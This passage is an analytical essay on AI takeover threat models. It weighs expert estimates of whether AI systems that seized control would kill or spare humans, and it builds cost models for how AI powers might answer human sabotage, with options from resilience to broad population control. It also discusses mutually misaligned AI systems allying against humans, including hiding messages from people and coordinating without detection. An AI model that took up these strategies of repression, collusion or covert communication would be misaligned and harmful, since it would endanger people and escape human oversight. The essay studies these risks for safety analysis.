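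With so few resources at stake, a very slight preference for keeping people alive or for killing them would be decisive. A trillionth of humanity's current resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that people would spend much more than that on many goals, including preserving the environment. He thinks it is overconfident to assume that an AI system would have no such preferences about the civilisation that created it. Soares answered that his post dealt only with AI systems that do not care about humans at all, and that an AI system with a slight interest in something like humans might replace humans with an altered version.

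Christiano still thinks a takeover could kill humanity, most likely through conflict between powerful AI systems, because one that grabbed resources a few days sooner could gain a much larger share. Weak AI systems might also kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because they had no easier way to make sure humans were harmless. An AI system might also have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a data centre. He thinks complete indifference is less likely than any of these.

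Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes on fatalities published by Redwood Research, largely agrees. He expects that sparing people would delay industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the available resources. It might take even less if the AI system boiled the oceans and kept people in a shelter. He sees about a 70 percent chance that an AI system would have some small reason to keep humans alive and that this reason would be enough. The reason might be its own values or a deal with others who care, perhaps aliens. It might not be enough if the system were very impatient or in a race with rivals.

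Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover comes mostly from industrial expansion, which he thinks has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone as a side effect. The rest comes from AI systems that want people dead and from the struggle for power. An AI system without complete control might kill most people to improve its chances of keeping power, though sparing them might help it keep human allies. His figures are rough. In the discussion under Soares's post, he first gave a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, then revised it to about 20 percent, which is inconsistent with a 25 percent chance of extinction. A reader of his notes thought the chance that an AI system would care even a little about people was at most 10 or 15 percent.

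Most of this dispute concerns a superintelligence that has already taken control. In the settlement scenario, several AI systems hold each other in check and humans can still do damage. The argument that sparing people takes almost no resources is weaker there, because each AI system has far fewer resources and must keep up with its rivals. Some commenters on Soares's post hoped that rival AI systems might trade with humans. One replied that the AI systems could still cooperate against humans, as colonial powers cooperated against colonized peoples while fighting one another. Christiano and Greenblatt also think an AI system would have the strongest incentive to kill people in these conditions. The main restraint would be that, until it had built enough robots, an AI system would need people to keep its power on.

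## Which response AI actors would choose

An AI actor has options between doing nothing and controlling everyone. It can tolerate some attacks, make each one less harmful, stop particular people, or combine these. The only comparison in the seventh premise is between broad population control and the harm it would prevent, but a sensible actor would also compare such control with these alternatives.

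### A simple cost model

Let λ be the number of attempted attacks a year that would succeed if nobody intervened, d the share of them that a measure prevents, and L the loss from each attack that gets through. The yearly cost of a response is then:

price of the measure + cost of the backlash + λ(1 − d)L

The backlash term covers losses such as strikes and lost trade. If a measure provokes new attacks, these raise λ instead.

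Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 2, targeted measures prevent 60 percent of attacks, and broad control prevents 90 percent but costs $50 billion a year more, including the backlash. On average, 0.8 attacks a year get through with targeted measures and 0.2 with broad control. Broad control therefore prevents 0.6 more attacks a year, so it pays only if L, the cost of each attack, is more than about $83 billion ($50 billion ÷ 0.6). That is about 1,400 times the alleged loss at Shannon Airport. If broad control cost $1.1 trillion a year more, roughly Bostrom's figure for monitoring everyone, each attack would have to cost more than $1.8 trillion.

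Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, made a similar calculation for the United States. By 2009, American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. Mueller and Stewart generously assumed that the extra money reduced the risk by 45 percentage points. To be worth its cost, it would have had to protect the country each year against 1,667 otherwise successful attacks that did $100 million of damage each, or 33 that did $5 billion each. Nobody knows how many attacks the spending prevented, but 1,667 a year is more than four a day, so their assumptions would have to be very wrong for the spending to be worth its cost against small attacks.

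### Resilience as a substitute for coercion

Resilience means limiting the harm from attacks that succeed, and it doesn't require finding the attacker. Suppose spare capacity, distant copies and stored parts cost $4 billion a year and reduce the loss from each attack by four-fifths. Targeted measures cost $2 billion a year and broad control costs $52 billion a year, including the cost of backlash in both cases. The table gives the total yearly cost, in billions of dollars, for different losses per attack without resilience. The numbers are again all invented.

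| Response | $1 billion per attack | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Resilience | 4.4 | 8 | 44 | 404 |
| Targeted measures | 2.8 | 10 | 82 | 802 |
| Resilience and targeted measures | 6.2 | 7.6 | 22 | 166 |
| Broad control | 52.2 | 54 | 72 | 252 |
| Resilience and broad control | 56 | 56.4 | 60 | 96 |

Doing nothing is cheapest when an attack costs $1 billion. At $10 billion and $100 billion, resilience combined with targeted measures is cheapest. Broad control is part of the cheapest response only in the last column, where it is combined with resilience. For an actor that has already paid for resilience, broad control is worthwhile only when an attack would cost more than $417 billion without protection, which is five times the earlier threshold.

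Mueller and Stewart make the same point about "critical infrastructure". They think the category should be empty, because a country that can't manage without something should build a backup, and the original would then no longer be critical. That is good advice for data centres, but a country can't build a backup for the people a pandemic would kill.

Resilience also has an advantage over guards and walls, which may just send attackers elsewhere. After American and other airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell steeply, but other hostage-taking rose greatly over the next three years, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023). Much of it was kidnapping, which caused more casualties than hijacking did in that decade. By contrast, if losing any one data centre barely interrupted an AI service, people who wanted to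 stop AI would have less reason to attack any of them.

Saboteurs might attack people instead of buildings. When the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, attacks on embassy grounds became rarer, but attacks on diplomats outside them became more common. An AI company that made its buildings almost invulnerable might similarly have to worry more about attacks on its staff on their way home.

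### Backlash and unrecoverable losses

Broad control loses much of its advantage if it provokes more people to attack. If it raises λ from 2 to 4, it lets 0.4 attacks a year through, and the loss per attack needed to justify its extra cost rises from $83 billion to $125 billion. If it raises λ to 8, as many attacks get through as with targeted measures, so the extra $50 billion prevents no additional attacks.

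A harsh response might also change the kind of attack. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2004) models a government that decides how hard to strike at terrorists, who then choose between an ordinary attack and a spectacular one. In the model, too harsh a response creates grievances and gives the terrorists more supporters. The paper is about organised groups, but anger at a harsh response could also turn a bystander into a second lone saboteur.

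An AI actor could try generosity instead, although a token gesture may not be enough. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* found that during the first Palestinian uprising and the quieter years after it, a few conciliatory acts by Israel led to more terrorism. Attacks declined only as these acts became more common.

A small chance of a loss the actor could never recover from can reverse the comparison. Suppose an ordinary attack costs $10 billion, but one in a thousand successful attacks causes a disaster costing $100 trillion. That risk raises the average loss by $100 billion, to $110 billion. Broad control now saves $66 billion a year for an extra $50 billion, so it is worth the cost, even though the other 999 attacks in every thousand are far too small to justify it.

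Broad control can also cause unrecoverable losses. A tyrant might seize the system and keep power permanently, or an AI actor's repression might start a war with humans that a rival could exploit. In the example, broad control is $16 billion a year better than targeted measures. If it also created a one in 6,000 chance each year of a $100 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be about $17 billion a year, and targeted measures would be better. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, but an actor that counts only the disasters control prevents, and not those it causes, will get the wrong answer.

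Mueller and Stewart consider a nuclear explosion in Manhattan that costs $5 trillion. Preventing one such attack every thirty years would justify the whole $75 billion a year, but they argue that someone who fears such an attack should spend the money on stopping nuclear terrorism rather than on protecting everything. For AI actors, the equivalent would be strict controls on the equipment and genetic material needed to make a pathogen.

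### Several AI powers

The model so far has a single decision-maker, who bears the burden of a measure and receives all the benefit. The settlement scenario has several AI powers, and each one's choice affects the others.

One power's repression may provoke attacks on other powers. In April 1986, American aircraft bombed the compound of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, because of his government's alleged support for the bombing of a West Berlin discotheque. Britain had let the Americans use its airbases, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorist attacks on both American and British interests jumped over the next three months. The surge lasted about a year. If a saboteur regards all AI systems as one enemy, an AI power might suffer such a backlash even if it had no part in the repression. The power that imposed the controls would then bear only part of the backlash, so it might impose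 more of them than it would if it were the only AI power.

An AI power that finds and stops a saboteur also protects every other power that person might have attacked, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose a search for saboteurs would cost $30 billion a year and save each of five AI powers $12 billion. Together they would save $60 billion, but none would pay for the search alone. If one power instead stood to save $35 billion, it would pay for the whole search, and the other four would benefit without paying. The same reasoning applies to broad control, so divided AI powers might impose less of it than a single ruler would.

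Guarding one's own sites has the opposite problem, because it tends to push attackers towards someone else's. Each power that adds guards gives its neighbours a reason to add more, and the weakest power ends up with the most attacks. Arce and Sandler (2005) find in *Counterterrorism* that governments therefore tend to favour defence over preemption, even when joint preemption would leave them all better off.

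AI powers might overcome this by pooling their resources. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could begin with small joint activities such as strikes, then learn to produce shared goods, and eventually tax one another to pay for common protection. Joint funding would make good detective work more affordable, but it would make broad control more affordable too.

### Saboteurs as deniable proxies

An AI power that wanted to weaken a rival without starting a war could shelter a human saboteur or give them money, information or an unrestricted hacking model. If it let that person choose the target, the victim would have even less evidence of who had helped.

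States already work through intermediaries, as the alleged Russian role in the Polish ground station fire illustrates. According to Tom's Hardware, the Western Pennsylvania fusion centre's warning about data centres also mentioned front companies as a possible way to reach American data and infrastructure, though it didn't describe an actual case of this. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that state-sponsored terrorism declined after the Cold War, which suggests that such help depends on how intense the rivalry between the powers is.

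Whether threats prevent such help depends on how likely the sponsor thinks it is to be identified. If an AI power gains 20 units from weakening a rival and would lose 50 from retaliation, the threat deters it only if it expects more than a 40 percent chance of being identified. The victim could threaten to retaliate on suspicion alone, but that is dangerous if some saboteurs really do act alone. If nine attacks in ten have no sponsor, a victim that blames a rival for every attack will be wrong nine times in ten and may start a war between AI powers.

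Proxies could therefore make human sabotage far more important than the number of violent people suggests. Past damage by people with an axe or a homemade device is a poor guide to what someone could do with a powerful AI system's help. More attacks would succeed and each could do more damage, so both λ and L would rise. An AI power that feared this would have a strong reason to watch humans, but it might do better to reach an agreement with its rivals, since they would be the source of the danger. Rivalry could also protect some humans, because a power that found them useful would not want another power to control or kill them.

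### Whether AI systems would unite against humans

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI powers would agree to exploit humans even if they disliked one another. It first gives technical reasons. Very capable AI systems might reason so similarly that each could predict what the others would do and keep a bargain they had never discussed. They might inspect one another's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of all their goals. They might also hide messages in ordinary text without humans being able to detect them. Humans could do none of this, so they could not join the agreement even if some AI system did not object to including them.

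The essay then argues that none of these abilities is necessary, because powerful parties communicate with one another faster and more often than they do with weak ones. Its example is a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. The tribe secretly offers to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations meet constantly, and the nation that received the offer hints at it to win small concessions. Once the other nation learns of the plan, it makes a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe.

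A commenter on the essay objects that colonial history mostly went differently. Colonising nations fought one another, with local peoples on both sides, and some of those peoples did better than others. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot, and the commenter thinks the choice of allies probably mattered. The reply was to ask how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. That is a fair question, but humans under a settlement would only need to be worth more to one AI power as allies than as victims, even if they didn't come out ahead.

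The same commenter doubted that every AI system would be wholly indifferent to humans. Systems that cared about people to some degree might form a coalition around that concern, and the others would then have to form their own. This seems to be the most important objection, because one strong AI power that wanted humans to do well could shelter them and make attacking them risky for the others.

Another commenter argued that companies can prevent such plots by designing AI systems to handle one request at a time and then forget it. A system that has five seconds to check a hospital treatment plan, and isn't told who is asking, has little opportunity to negotiate an alliance. This design may be good for present-day services, but AI powers that own land and weapons would have memories and could talk to anyone.

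The essay makes a good case that rivalry among AI systems would not be enough to protect humans. It doesn't show that an alliance would want to control everyone, since its members might agree on a settlement because it would take fewer resources from each of them. If they did want broad control, an alliance would make it easier, because no member would shelter fugitives or supply them with weapons.

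### Four kinds of AI actor

The cost model's results differ between actors because each actor counts different things as costs. The table keeps the earlier assumption that broad control prevents 0.6 more attacks a year than targeted measures, and varies only how much more broad control costs the actor. The costs are invented, and the likely responses are judgements.

| AI actor | Extra yearly cost of broad control | Loss per attack at which it pays | Likely response |
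|---|---|---|---|
| Today's companies and democratic states | $50 billion | $83 billion | Resilience, policing and limits on dangerous materials |
| AI systems that still need human workers | $200 billion | $333 billion | The same, with much stricter protection against pathogens |
| Self-sufficient AI systems indifferent to humans | $1 billion | $1.7 billion | Separation from humans and limits on their technology, or killing |
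| AI systems that value human freedom | $850 billion | $1.4 trillion | Resilience and a few narrow restrictions |

**Today's companies and states.** Companies will mostly respond to sabotage by buying backups, hiring guards and calling the police. Democratic governments have to answer to the voters they would restrict. No lone saboteur has done damage to AI infrastructure that comes close to justifying broad control.

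Governments don't always follow such calculations, however. Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs extra security can never be proven wrong. If no attack follows, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. But restraint can also be politically safe. After a bombing in Lebanon killed 241 American servicemen in 1983, President Reagan made a few speeches, eventually withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year.

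Broad control is therefore more likely to develop gradually than to follow from a single decision. Boguslaw reports that AI industry groups have spent months seeking wider sharing of information about citizens, which would be one small step. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) makes a stronger claim about one company, but that claim remains unconfirmed. Neither step would coerce everyone, but each new source of data makes coercion easier for a later government. An engineered pandemic could change the likely response within weeks, as could a government that already wanted to control its population and used sabotage as an excuse. An autocracy that can ignore most of the backlash would also need less reason to impose broad control than a democracy would.

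AI systems that still need human workers would lose output if they confined people to their homes. They would also depend on the goodwill of technicians who have keys to the buildings and know how to break the machines, and a workforce that hated its rulers would contain many potential saboteurs. These systems would probably tolerate some vandalism and look for individual attackers. They would be much less tolerant of anyone working with dangerous pathogens, because they could not survive the loss of their workers.

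AI actors that needed human workers would not necessarily leave them free. Slave owners extracted labour by force for centuries, and an AI system with good sensors might be able to tell deliberate damage from an honest mistake. If forced labour were nearly as productive as willing labour, broad control would become much more attractive. It would also become more attractive as robots took over the essential jobs, so humans who wanted lasting protection would have to secure it before then.

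**Self-sufficient AI systems indifferent to humans.** Human misery would not deter such a system, and its machines could enforce rules with little effort, so the seventh premise is most plausible here. But those machines would also make alternatives easy, such as moving its hardware underground, out to sea or into space. Once people could no longer reach anything important, there would be little point in monitoring them. Separation, combined with a ban on the technology needed to build a rival AI system, looks more likely than making everyone wear a camera.

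Killing is also a serious possibility, though a rival willing to defend humans, the danger of retaliation, or a slight preference for keeping people alive could prevent it. This is the least certain of the four judgements because it depends on the goals of a kind of system nobody has built.

**AI systems that value human freedom** would count restrictions as a loss in themselves, and would rather rebuild a data centre every year than put a whole country under curfew. If such a system valued each person's loss of freedom at only $100 a year, restricting eight billion people would add $800 billion to the annual cost of broad control, bringing it to the $850 billion in the table.

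The risk of a deadly pathogen could still lead an AI system that values freedom to favor broad control, because people killed by a pandemic have no freedom either. Suppose such control would reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That would save an average of nine million lives a year, which a system that cared about people could not easily dismiss. It would first look for a narrower measure, such as monitoring only people who choose to work with dangerous organisms. Its choice would also depend heavily on how it defined freedom. A system that gave equal weight to the freedom of everyone who might ever live could decide to restrict the present generation for the sake of all later ones.
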